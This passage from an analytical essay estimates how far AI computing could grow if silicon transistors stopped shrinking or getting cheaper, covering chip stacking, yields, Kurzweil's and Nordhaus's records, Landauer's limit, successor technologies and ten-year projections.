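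More layers soon become impractical, because heat from the layer furthest from the cooler has to pass through all the others. Suppose 10 micrometres of wiring and insulation separate neighbouring layers and conduct heat about as well as glass (1 watt per metre per degree). The heat from one B200-like layer then causes a temperature difference of about 6°C across the gap. With four layers, the three gaps carry the heat of one, two and three layers, so the differences are about 6, 12 and 19°C, or 37°C in total.

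NVIDIA cools Rubin with water at 45°C. If the hottest transistors must stay below 95°C, they can be at most 50°C hotter than the water. Two layers leave 44°C of that difference for the cooler, which has to remove 125 watts per cm². Four layers leave only 13°C, and the cooler has to remove 250 watts per cm², so it would have to be nearly seven times as effective. Thinner layers or better conductors would help, and IBM lists heat-conducting bonding material among the things nanostacks still need. Memory dies use far less power per unit of area than busy arithmetic circuits, which is why stacks of 12 are already practical.

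Supplying the power is also difficult. At around 1 volt, 1,000 watts requires a current of about 1,000 amps. Losses in the wiring rise with the square of the current, so doubling the current through the same wires quadruples the loss. Cerebras reduces these losses by putting the voltage converters very close to the wafer. IBM brings power in from the back of its chip.

Designers can also use a second layer of transistors to run both layers more slowly. Suppose that running them at 80% of the original clock speed allows the voltage to drop to 90% of its original level. Together, the two layers do 1.6 times as much work as one layer at full speed, using 1.3 times the power (2 × 0.8 × 0.9²). Shorter wires save a little more energy. But voltages can't fall much further, so designers can't repeat this many times.

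AMD's MI455X shows roughly how this works out in a real product. It has 72% more transistors than its predecessor, and ServeTheHome puts its power at more than 2 kilowatts, up at least 43% from 1.4. Power per transistor therefore fell by at most about 17%, even with a newer process.

IBM's nanostack looks manageable by the same test. With twice as many transistors in the same area, each using 41% less energy for the same work, power per square centimetre would rise by 18% at the same speed. If the explainer's figure of 70% less energy is right, power per square centimetre would fall by 40%.

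### Yield and cost

Unless the manufacturer tests each die before combining them, one defective die can make the whole package fail. If 60% of dies work, the chance that two untested dies both work is 0.6², or 36%. The table shows how many dies a factory has to make for each working package, assuming that assembly never fails.

| Dies in the package | Chance that all work, untested | Dies made per working package, untested | Dies made per working package, tested first |
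|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 13% | 31 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0.6% | About 1,650 | 17 |

Testing dies before assembly makes ten-die packages possible, but assembly can still fail. If each attachment succeeded 99% of the time, only 74% of packages with ten dies and 20 memory stacks would work. Manufacturers evidently do better on today's packages. TSMC reports that more than 98% of its 5.5-reticle packages work, according to TrendForce (2026).

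Packaging yield has a large effect on the price of a device. Epoch AI estimates losses of about $1,000 per B200, on roughly $4,900 of dies, memory and packaging, which implies that about one package in six fails. A 98% yield would cut the loss to about $100, saving $900, twice what NVIDIA would save if the cost per transistor halved. This comparison is rough because the two yield figures may not cover the same steps.

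Bonding two finished dies can't by itself make transistors cheaper, because the second die costs as much as the first and the bonding adds to the cost. Splitting a large die into smaller ones can save money. With Epoch AI's wafer price and defect rate, one good 800 mm² die costs about $440 and two good 400 mm² dies cost about $340 in total, but the extra assembly can easily use up the $100 saved.

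Building a second layer directly on a finished wafer could be cheaper, because it doesn't need another full wafer. But the factory can't test the layers separately and choose the good ones. Suppose the second layer costs a fraction c of the original wafer, and each layer of a die works with probability y. The wafer now costs 1 + c times as much and each die has twice the transistors, but only a share y² of the dies work instead of y. The cost per working transistor changes by a factor of

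(1 + c) / (2y),

so it falls only if c is less than 2y − 1.

If each layer has a yield of 60%, the second layer must cost less than 20% of the original wafer, or $3,400 on a $17,000 wafer. The limit rises to about 55%, or $9,300, at 77%, the yield of a 400 mm² die, and to 80%, or $13,600, at 90%. Spare circuits raise the effective yield, so the second layer of a large chip may not have to be so cheap. IBM's method has the same problem because it bonds whole wafers and can't pair good dies only with other good dies.

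### Costs on a process that nobody replaces

If new processes stopped bringing smaller or cheaper transistors, manufacturers could keep using the last good process for decades. Wafer prices and yields would then have much longer to improve than they do today. A machine used for 15 years instead of five costs a third as much per wafer. Engineers would also have more time to remove causes of defects, use less material, and shorten the process. Better printing machines can also make an unchanged pattern more cheaply. IBM expects ASML's newest machines to draw its finest wires in one step instead of many.

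The next table shows an invented example in which the machines last three times as long, running costs fall by a fifth, and the manufacturer's margin stays at half the price.

| Part of the wafer price | New process | Long-lived process |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and buildings | $4,500 | $1,500 |
| Materials, power, labour and upkeep | $4,000 | $3,200 |
| Manufacturer's margin, including research | $8,500 | $4,700 |
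| Price | $17,000 | $9,400 |

If the yield of B200-sized dies also rose from 60% to 75%, the cost per billion transistors would fall from $4.26 to $1.88. Over ten years, that is about 8% a year, compared with the 17% a year that Mack estimated for the decade to 2015. Most of the fall could happen only once, because yield can't rise above 100% and a machine's purchase cost can be paid off only once.

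The saving also depends on competition. If the manufacturer kept its margin at $8,500 per wafer, the same transistors would cost $2.64 per billion. Rivals would catch up more easily once the process stopped changing, which should push margins down, but strong demand for AI chips could keep margins high for years.

Older processes that stayed in production give some support to this picture. In 2026, TSMC is introducing a new version of its "16 nm" process for chips that control displays, ten years after NVIDIA used "16 nm" for the P100. TSMC compares it with a "28 nm" version, from a generation NVIDIA was using in 2012, so some customers evidently found the older process good enough for a long time. The first Bitcoin-mining chips also used old processes because they were cheap. None of this shows how fast the price of a single process falls. Old processes may be cheap partly because the most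 demanding customers have moved to newer ones, which wouldn't happen if there were no newer ones.

Manufacturers can also keep improving a process after its launch. TSMC's N2U, a version of its "2 nm" process due in 2028, makes logic 2% to 3% denser and cuts power by 8% to 10% at the same speed. Small gains like these could continue for some years after the last major generation.

### Count, cost and power in the three cases

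| Case | Transistors per device | Cost per device | Power per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of shrinking | Rise with stacked transistors and larger packages | Rises with the silicon used; added layers save money only if they are cheap and yield well | Rises more slowly than the count if shorter wires and lower voltages save energy |
| End of density growth | Rise only with the total area of silicon | Rises almost in proportion to the count, less what a mature process saves | Rises in proportion to the count at the same speed and voltage |
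| End of falling cost | Rise for buyers willing to pay | The transistors' part of the bill rises in proportion to the count | Depends on whether the energy per switch still falls |

The end of density growth is the hardest of these cases for hardware designers. A ten-die package made with the B200's transistors would have just over a trillion of them, five times as many as the B200. The dies would cost about $4,500 instead of $900, or about $2,000 if the process matured as in the invented example. At the same speed, the package would use about 5,000 watts. Someone with a fixed supply of electricity would get no more arithmetic capacity from it than from five B200s, although faster links between the dies could keep more of that capacity in use.

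## Judging whether another technology would take over

All the gains estimated so far would come from computers that still use silicon transistors. Some people expect a different device to replace the transistor, as the transistor replaced the vacuum tube. They therefore expect computing as a whole to hardly slow down when transistors stop shrinking.

### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy on each of 49 famous twentieth-century calculators and computers. These machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays (switches moved by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off near its limit. Another technology then takes over, so computing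 power keeps growing exponentially. On this view, Moore's law is only the latest of five S-curves.

Kurzweil also found that growth was speeding up. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He attributed this to feedback, in which better computers help engineers design the next ones and people spend more on computing as it improves.

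Two of his forecasts can now be checked. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits taking over, but transistors were still shrinking that year. He also expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in about 2023. The blog post *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* lists hardware from 2023, and its best entry, NVIDIA's H100, offers 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second per $1,000. A commenter pointed out that the list ignores the tensor cores of a cheaper NVIDIA card, the RTX 4090. With them, the $1,600 card could do 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 4.1 × 10^14 per $1,000. The forecast is still 48 times higher, and adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, the forecast will come true about ten years late.

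The post defends Kurzweil's curve and extends it to a roughly thousandfold improvement in computing per dollar between 2023 and 2030. That requires computing per dollar to double more than once a year. 8-bit performance per dollar only about doubled between the H100 of 2022 and the B200 of 2024.

### What the long record supports

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 computing devices with a person calculating by hand. His cost figures cover both buying and running a machine. The rates below are from his statistical fit, converted to ordinary percentages.

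| Period | Main technology | Fall in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Hand, mechanical and electromechanical | 0.6% | Over a century |
| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | Vacuum tubes, then transistors | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors, then the first microprocessors | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | Microprocessors | 19% | 3.2 years |
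| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 52% | 0.9 years |
| After 1995 | Microprocessors | 46% | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus could not distinguish the rate before 1945 from zero, and he found a sharp break in the trend around 1944. Kurzweil's three-year doubling would have cut the cost of computing 10,000-fold between 1910 and 1950, but Nordhaus's rates imply only a 12-fold fall. Part of the difference probably comes from running costs, because a clerk still had to operate each calculator. Only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940 have price and performance figures that Nordhaus considered reasonably reliable. Estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three, but errors of that size are too small to explain the gap between 12 and 10,000.

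The investor Steve Jurvetson extended Kurzweil's chart in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) and described the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The same history has therefore been drawn as a straight line, an accelerating curve, and a flat stretch followed by a steep one. Nordhaus's version deserves the most weight because he documented his sources and tested whether the slope changed.

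Nordhaus's data support part of Kurzweil's argument. The cost of computing kept falling quickly as computers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. But the data don't show a steady decline since the 1890s, and the move from mechanical to electromechanical calculators did little to reduce costs. Progress also slowed in the 1970s and early 1980s, even though transistor counts were rising fast, and Nordhaus could not determine why.

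On a logarithmic scale, 56% of the fall in the cost of computation between 1945 and 2005 came after 1975, when the basic technology hardly changed. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

### Objections and replies

Computing has changed technology only twice since 1945, from vacuum tubes to transistors and then from individual transistors to integrated circuits. If each change had a 50% chance of going smoothly, there would still be a 25% chance that both did. Only the first change replaced the switch itself, because integrated circuits are also made of transistors. Jurvetson also counts the moves from CPUs to GPUs and then to specialized AI chips, but all three use silicon transistors, and their gains are the design gains already estimated.

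The choice of machines is another weakness of Jurvetson's chart. Machines often become famous because they are unusually good, and Jurvetson acknowledges that thousands of others lie below his line, including everything Intel made in the previous 15 years. Plotting only the best machines is defensible, since buyers can choose them. But the chart also switches from general-purpose computing to 8-bit AI arithmetic, and its last point is a forecast for an analogue chip from Mythic. That forecast depends on smaller transistors, because it assumes Mythic moves from an old "40 nm" process to a newer one.

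Earlier successors were also working before the old technology disappeared. In Nordhaus's data, transistor computers appear in 1956 and vacuum-tube computers continue until 1961. Microprocessors appear in 1971, eight years before the last machines built from separate transistors. Costs were falling 36% a year in the decade before transistors arrived, so vacuum-tube computers were apparently still improving. Transistors took over because they were better and available, not because the industry needed a replacement.

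Kurzweil's defenders reply that successors often look unpromising before they take over. One commenter on the blog post adds that people who declared further progress in computing per dollar impossible have always been wrong. This is a fair answer to claims that no successor can exist, but it isn't a reason to expect one in a particular decade.

A new device must also compete with an industry that has refined silicon for more than half a century. According to *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), a news summary, six of the largest cloud companies are on track to spend over $700 billion this year on computing infrastructure. Suppose a new device starts out ten times as expensive per calculation as silicon, but the number of calculations it performs per dollar grows 40% a year. If silicon improves by 20% a year on the same measure, the new device needs about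 15 years to catch up. If silicon stops improving, it needs only about seven, so a stall would make replacement easier. Someone would still have to cover the extra cost during those seven years, or find customers who need the device for another reason.

The blog post's author also replies that chips can get cheaper without getting better. That is true, but the cost of electricity limits how much cheaper computing can get. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that an H100 costing $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if the chip were free, its calculations would still cost about an eleventh as much as they do now.

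### Landauer's limit

Lasting progress therefore requires using less energy per calculation, and physics sets a minimum for ordinary computers. Rolf Landauer derived it in 1961 from the second law of thermodynamics:

- The entropy of a system is k ln W, where W is the number of states it could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin.
- A memory cell holding an unknown bit has two possible states. Erasing the bit sets the cell to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves one state.
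- The cell's entropy therefore falls from k ln 2 to k ln 1, which is zero.
- Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that means releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat.

At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, the limit is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^−21, which is kT without the ln 2.)

The table compares this with their figures for modern chips. The last row divides the H100's power rating by its peak speed.

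| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, theoretical minimum | 2.9 × 10^−21 | 1 |
| Switching one logic gate | 10^−16 to 10^−13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit operation, logic only | 1.5 × 10^−13 | 52 million |
| One 16-bit operation, whole H100 | 7 × 10^−13 | 250 million |

The low end of the range for a gate fits new chips better, because a gate at the high end would use two-thirds as much energy as a whole 16-bit operation. According to the news summary, today's chips use less than a million times Landauer's limit of kT ln 2. That figure must be for a single switching event. An arithmetic operation needs many of these events, so even a perfect conventional chip would use more than kT ln 2 per operation.

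Landauer's limit also conflicts with Kurzweil's forecast, although he expected physical limits not to matter this century. A 1,000-watt computer can erase at most 3.5 × 10^23 bits per second at room temperature. By the formula Kurzweil fitted to his data, $1,000 would buy more than that many calculations per second by about 2043. The growth he forecast would have to slow by then, unless computers could calculate without erasing bits.

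### The ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues, who worked with Epoch AI, estimated how efficient conventional digital chips could become. They added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches per operation. Each switch also charges one wire of length L, with capacitance C per metre, to a voltage V. The researchers chose a range for each quantity:

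| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre (C) | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 farads |
| Wire length per switch (L) | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Even the lowest energy per switch is about ten times Landauer's limit, because a switch that stored only the limit's energy would make too many errors. The lowest number of switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, roughly a tenth of which switch in each operation.

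At the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges, the transistors use 5.2 × 10^−17 joules per operation and the wires 5.5 × 10^−17. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations of values, and their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation either way runs from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

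The B200 has used up some of this margin. It performs 2.25 × 10^12 operations per joule with 16-bit numbers, which leaves a factor of about 130. The factor is about 520 with 4-bit numbers, because the B200 is four times as fast with them, not 16 times.

According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the best AI chips double in efficiency about every two years. At 40% a year, a 207-fold gain takes 16 years, so the trend that includes the H100 would reach its ceiling in about 2038. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* uses the same estimate of the gain possible with current technology, about two orders of magnitude, and allows about six in total if chips approach Landauer's limit.

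### Why a distant limit is not a path

A physical limit rules out anything beyond it, but engineers may not know how to reach it. For example, the news summary reports a gap of about 35 orders of magnitude between today's computing speed and the theoretical maximum, yet clock speeds have barely risen since the mid-2000s because of heat.

The 207-fold estimate depends on improvements that nobody has planned. The 2022 edition of the industry's roadmap, the IRDS, projected a supply voltage of 0.6 volts, no reduction in wire capacitance for 15 years, and a gate pitch of 38 nm in 2037. Under Ho and colleagues' rule, that pitch implies 190 nm of wire per switch. With these values and the midpoint of 300 switches, their formula gives only about 11 times the H100's efficiency. Most of that gain would come from designs that use fewer switches per operation.

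Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) describes conventional logic as "fast approaching practical limits". That description fits the 11-fold result better than the 207-fold one. Voltage matters most because energy rises with its square, and voltage has hardly fallen since Dennard scaling ended.

### Candidates and what people have built

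Kurzweil named several possible successors in 2001, including carbon nanotubes, three-dimensional silicon chips, and optical, DNA and quantum computing. Of these, only three-dimensional chips have become common in computers, mostly as stacked memory, and they still use silicon transistors.

**Two-dimensional materials** are the closest to production because they replace only the silicon channel and keep the rest of the transistor. James reported that imec, ASML and TSMC made such transistors in 2026 on full-size 300 mm wafers, with gates 28 nm long. They are spaced no more closely than today's silicon transistors, and at their 94% yield, the chance that all 300 transistors in a simple 4-bit multiplier work is about one in 115 million. Even with far better yields, thinner channels would mainly let transistors keep shrinking, because heat would still make electrons leak at low voltages.

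**Reversible computing** avoids Landauer's limit by not erasing information. An ordinary AND gate erases information because you can't tell from an output of 0 which inputs produced it. Reversible logic keeps enough information to recover the inputs, so the computer can return much of the electrical energy to its power supply.

The circuit must charge slowly to recover the energy. Charging a gate suddenly wastes half of CV², where C is now the total capacitance. Raising the voltage steadily over a time t wastes only about CV² × RC/t, where R is the resistance and t is much longer than RC. Halving the speed therefore halves the loss per operation, but the owner needs twice as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. Suppose a reversible version of the H100 ran at a tenth of the speed and used a tenth of the energy per operation. Ten of them would replace one H100 and save about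 $2,700 of electricity over five years, but the nine extra chips would cost $270,000 at $30,000 each.

Reversible computing could become worthwhile if chips became very cheap compared with the electricity needed to run them. The hardware is at an early stage. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported a test chip that recovered some of the energy it used, but the chip is far from a competitive processor.

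**Superconducting circuits** carry current without resistance, but usually only at around 4 kelvin. Landauer's limit is 75 times lower there than at 300 kelvin, but cooling cancels the gain. Moving one joule of heat from 4 to 300 kelvin takes at least 74 joules of work (296/4), for a total of 75 joules. Real refrigerators need several hundred joules or more, so the chip itself must use hundreds of times less energy than a silicon chip to match silicon's total energy use. In 2020 a group at Yokohama National University demonstrated a 4-bit processor with more than 20,000 superconducting junctions. That is more switches than the Intel 4004 had, but the H100 has about four million times as many. The junctions are also much larger than transistors, which makes large memories difficult to build.

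**Optical computing** can be very fast, and researchers demonstrated an all-optical system with a clock above 100 GHz in 2025. But light beams don't easily switch one another, and optical parts are large. Even a part one micrometre square would take up the area of about 100 of the H100's transistors. Light is more promising for moving data. Sending a 16-bit number off a chip electrically takes 16 to 160 picojoules by Ho and colleagues' figures, at least 100 times the energy of the arithmetic. Optical links could reduce that energy, but the chips at each end would still need transistors.

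Quantum computers can greatly speed up certain calculations, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, by making many possible states interfere. They offer no comparable advantage for ordinary addition and multiplication, and their error-corrected operations are far slower and more expensive than a silicon chip's.

Another technology is unlikely to replace silicon transistors within ten years, because new kinds of switches take a long time to develop. The transistor was invented in 1947 and took six to nine years to reach computers, which then needed only thousands of them. A modern processor needs billions of almost perfect switches, and imec doesn't plan to use atom-thin channels until about 2041. A forecast to 2036 should therefore assume that nearly all computing still runs on silicon transistors.

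## Working out the effect on the total computing available for AI

If transistors stop improving and nothing replaces silicon within ten years, AI companies can still get more computing power by buying more chips. The effect of a halt therefore depends on how much of the growth in AI computing comes from better chips and how much comes from buying more chips.

### Better chips and more chips

The computing power that companies buy in a year is

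computing bought = spending × price-performance.

A training run, in which a company creates one AI model, uses only some of the world's chips, for a limited time and below their peak speed:

operations in a training run = computing power in service × share of chips used × running time × utilization.

Utilization is the fraction of peak performance that the training program reaches.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the operations used to train leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Dividing 5 by 3.5 gives 1.43-fold a year as the growth due to cheaper computing. Epoch AI's separate measurement of price-performance is close to this, at 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If price-performance stopped improving now and everything else continued, training runs would still grow 3.5-fold a year. After three years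 they would be 43 times as large as today's, instead of 125 times.

Chips play a similar role in an earlier breakdown by Epoch AI, which starts in 2018. Each year the chips used for training became 1.41 times as fast, companies used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips accounted for about 27% of the growth in training compute.

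Training runs can't keep growing fivefold a year for long, because the total supply of computing grows more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI finds, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The remaining factor of two has to come from the share of chips used, running time and utilization. Over ten years it would compound to about a thousandfold, and all three of these have limits:

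- **Share of chips.** At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less computing power than 4 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, out of a world total equal to about 16 million. Taking over every other AI chip in the world would have given them roughly four times as much.
- **Running time.** Training runs have grown about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. Long runs are unattractive partly because chips and methods improve while a run is under way, so slower progress in chips would make somewhat longer runs worthwhile.
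- **Utilization.** Constantin's essay put the usual range at 30% to 75%, so a program at 40% could gain at most a factor of 2.5.

Over a decade, training runs can grow only slightly faster than the total computing available, so the total is more useful to forecast.

### How Epoch AI measures price-performance

For each quarter since the start of 2023, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides the total by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. A chip that sells in large numbers therefore counts for more than a better one that few people buy.

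Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. NVIDIA's B200 scores 36 with 16-bit values (2.25 petaFLOPS × 16), 8-bit values (4.5 × 8) and 4-bit values (9 × 4). Switching to shorter numbers therefore doesn't raise performance by this measure, though it contributes to the thousandfold gain Huang claims.

A trend fitted to the twelve quarters shows price-performance growing 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or doubling every 1.7 years. But price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The trend therefore largely reflects one change of generation, and a fit that ended a year earlier would have shown much slower growth.

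Longer records give some support to a rate of this size. NVIDIA's 2025 GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as fast, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high. That is also growth of 49% a year over nine years, although it includes the one-off gain from tensor cores. Epoch AI found slower growth among 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, with performance per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, or every 2.07 years for the models that AI researchers typically used.

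### Where the growth since 2023 came from

Epoch AI's quarterly table can be used to separate the effect of better chips from that of larger orders. In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent $3.8 billion and got on average 0.92 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. In the last quarter of 2025, they spent $60.1 billion and got 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar. Spending rose 15.9-fold and price-performance 2.5-fold, so the computing bought per quarter rose about 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.5-fold increase is a quarter of a 40-fold increase, so price-performance accounted for about 25% of the growth.

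That share changed a great deal from year to year:

| Period | Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Share of growth from price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2023 | 4.1-fold | None | 0% |
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 29% |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 57% |
| Whole period | 15.9-fold | 2.5-fold | 25% |

In 2023, companies got more computing entirely by spending more. By 2025, better chips contributed more than extra spending did. The 25% figure is accurate for the whole period, but it is weak evidence that chip progress hardly matters, because it reflects a surge in spending that had already slowed.

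### Sellers' margins

Price-performance also depends on how much profit the seller takes. In Epoch AI's table, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300 by late 2025, but the table uses the price customers pay for NVIDIA's chip and the price Google pays the partners that make the TPU. If Google had sold the TPU at a gross margin of 60%, keeping 60% of the price after paying for the chip, the advantage would have disappeared. NVIDIA's overall margin is about 73%, so the gap isn't evidence that the TPU is a better design.

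This difference in pricing doesn't seem to have inflated the growth rate. For the NVIDIA chips that the table lists by name, price-performance rose 2.8-fold over the whole period, slightly more than the average for all chips. Part of that rise came from lower real prices rather than better engineering. The H100 went from 0.80 to 1.00 on Epoch AI's scale because its estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation lowered the real price further.

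Lower profit margins on chips could partly offset a halt in transistor progress. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so a margin of 80% gives a price of $32,000. At a margin of 60%, NVIDIA would charge $16,000, and price-performance would double. That equals 1.7 years of progress at the recent rate, but even selling at cost would bring only a fivefold gain. The total cost of a data centre would also fall by a smaller percentage than chip prices, because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes, chip prices don't cover servers, networks and buildings. If chips made up half the cost of a data centre, halving their price would buy only 1.33 times as much computing for the same total.

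### A ten-year projection

The three cases in which transistors "stop" lead to quite different amounts of computing by late 2036. The projection rests on these assumptions:

- Without any halt, price-performance would keep growing 49% a year, or 54-fold in ten years.
- Transistors supply either a quarter of that growth (the low share) or three-quarters (the high share), measured in logarithms. This is the range found for past gains.
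- All other causes of progress continue at their old pace, and sellers' margins stay the same.
- After the end of shrinking, transistors contribute at 40% of their old pace. imec plans to double logic density about every seven years, while NVIDIA's chips took about three between the V100 and the B200.
- After the end of density growth, mature factories make devices a third cheaper, which raises price-performance 1.5-fold. Making only the processor dies a third cheaper would cut the cost of a B200 by about 5%, so most of this saving has to come from memory and packaging.
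- After the end of falling cost, transistors add nothing to price-performance.
- Spending on chips either stays flat or rises fivefold, which is 17% a year.

Each halt begins at once. This is pessimistic, at least for shrinking, which imec expects to continue until about 2030.

| Case | Computing bought, flat spending, low share | Flat spending, high share | Fivefold spending, low share | Fivefold spending, high share |
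|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 54-fold | 54-fold | 270-fold | 270-fold |
| End of shrinking | 30-fold | 9-fold | 150-fold | 45-fold |
| End of density growth | 30-fold | 4-fold | 150-fold | 20-fold |
| End of falling cost | 20-fold | 2.7-fold | 100-fold | 14-fold |

Even the worst combination leaves growth of about 10% a year with no increase in spending, but every figure is far below the recent trend of 2.5-fold a year. Growth in AI computing is going to slow whether or not transistors stop improving. Ten more years of the recent trend would multiply the computing bought by about 9,500, which would require spending to rise 177-fold even if transistors kept improving. Buyers were spending at a rate of $240 billion a year at the end of 2025, and if the trends continued through 2026, they are now spending about $400 billion. A 177-fold rise would take that to some $70 trillion a year, more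 than half of what the world economy now produces.

The next table shows how much the result changes when one assumption moves from one end of its range to the other.

| Assumption | Range | Change in computing bought |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors' share of past gains | A quarter to three-quarters | 7.3-fold, or 3.3-fold if stacking continues |
| Spending | Flat to fivefold | 5-fold |
| Underlying growth in price-performance | 36% to 66% a year | 1.6-fold with the high share, 4.5-fold with the low share (end of falling cost) |
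| Which kind of halt occurs | The three cases | 3.3-fold with the high share, 1.5-fold with the low share |
| Seller's gross margin | 80% to 60% | 2-fold |

The share of progress that comes from transistors matters most if density or cost stops improving, because it determines how much progress would remain without their contribution. If stacking continues, spending matters more. The range assumed for spending is partly a choice, and if it ran from a halving to a tenfold rise, spending would be the largest uncertainty in every case.

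The low-share results are probably too optimistic. They depend on a 20-fold gain in ten years from causes other than transistors, but the design gains still available with a fixed number of transistors came to at most about 12-fold, even counting the gains from shorter numbers, which Epoch AI's measure leaves out. The rest would have to come from lower profit margins or cheaper memory.

Some evidence suggests that the 2.7-fold result is somewhat too low. Constantin cites estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the "28 nm" generation. If that is right, the price-performance of AI chips has grown quickly for 15 years without cheaper transistors. But Intel and Mack estimate that costs kept falling after 2011, and tensor cores arrived during those years, so the evidence doesn't make the 20-fold result likely.

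### Electricity and money

The projection leaves out electricity, which could limit computing before money does. If performance per watt kept growing at its past rate of 40% a year, it would rise 29-fold in ten years. The table applies the same low and high transistor shares to this gain. It assumes that the energy used per switch keeps falling at 40% of its old pace, and stops falling once density stops growing.

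| Case | Performance per watt, low share | Performance per watt, high share | Power for a year's chips, fivefold spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 29-fold | 29-fold | 9 times today's |
| End of shrinking | 17-fold | 6-fold | 7 to 8 times |
| End of density growth | 12-fold | 2.3-fold | 9 to 12 times |
| End of falling cost | 17-fold | 6-fold | 2 to 6 times |

The combination of the high share and the end of density growth is the worst for anyone short of electricity. Buyers would get 20 times as much computing as today for about 9 times the power, compared with 45 times as much for 7 times the power after the end of shrinking.

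Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. According to Brookings, all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. World consumption therefore averaged about 3,200 gigawatts, about 100 times AI's capacity. If AI computing kept growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency kept improving 40% a year, AI would need as much electricity as the world used in 2024 in about eight years. If efficiency stopped improving, it would take about five years.

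Large increases are still possible before then. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites an estimate by RAND, a research organization, that AI data centres could need up to 327 gigawatts by 2030. Operators could also reduce the power used by everything other than GPUs. GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, so giving them all of it would allow at most 2.5 times as much computing.

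Suppose the power supply for AI rises tenfold to 300 gigawatts and then stays there. From that point, the computing in service can grow only as fast as performance per watt. It would grow 40% a year at the recent pace, but only 9% a year once transistor density stops growing, assuming the high transistor share.

Spending is also approaching limits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding. Epoch AI also estimates that each tenfold increase in a project's scale adds about a year between planning it and using it. That would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster of AI computers from about 2030 to about 2035.

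Because of these limits, a halt in transistor progress would do more harm later than it would today. Computing sold now grows 2.5-fold a year, and it would still grow about 1.7-fold (2.5/1.49) if price-performance stopped improving. Once spending grows only 5% a year, the same halt would cut growth from 56% a year to 5%. Better chips accounted for a quarter of the growth between 2023 and 2025, but they would account for nearly all of it once spending growth slows to that rate.

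### Older chips

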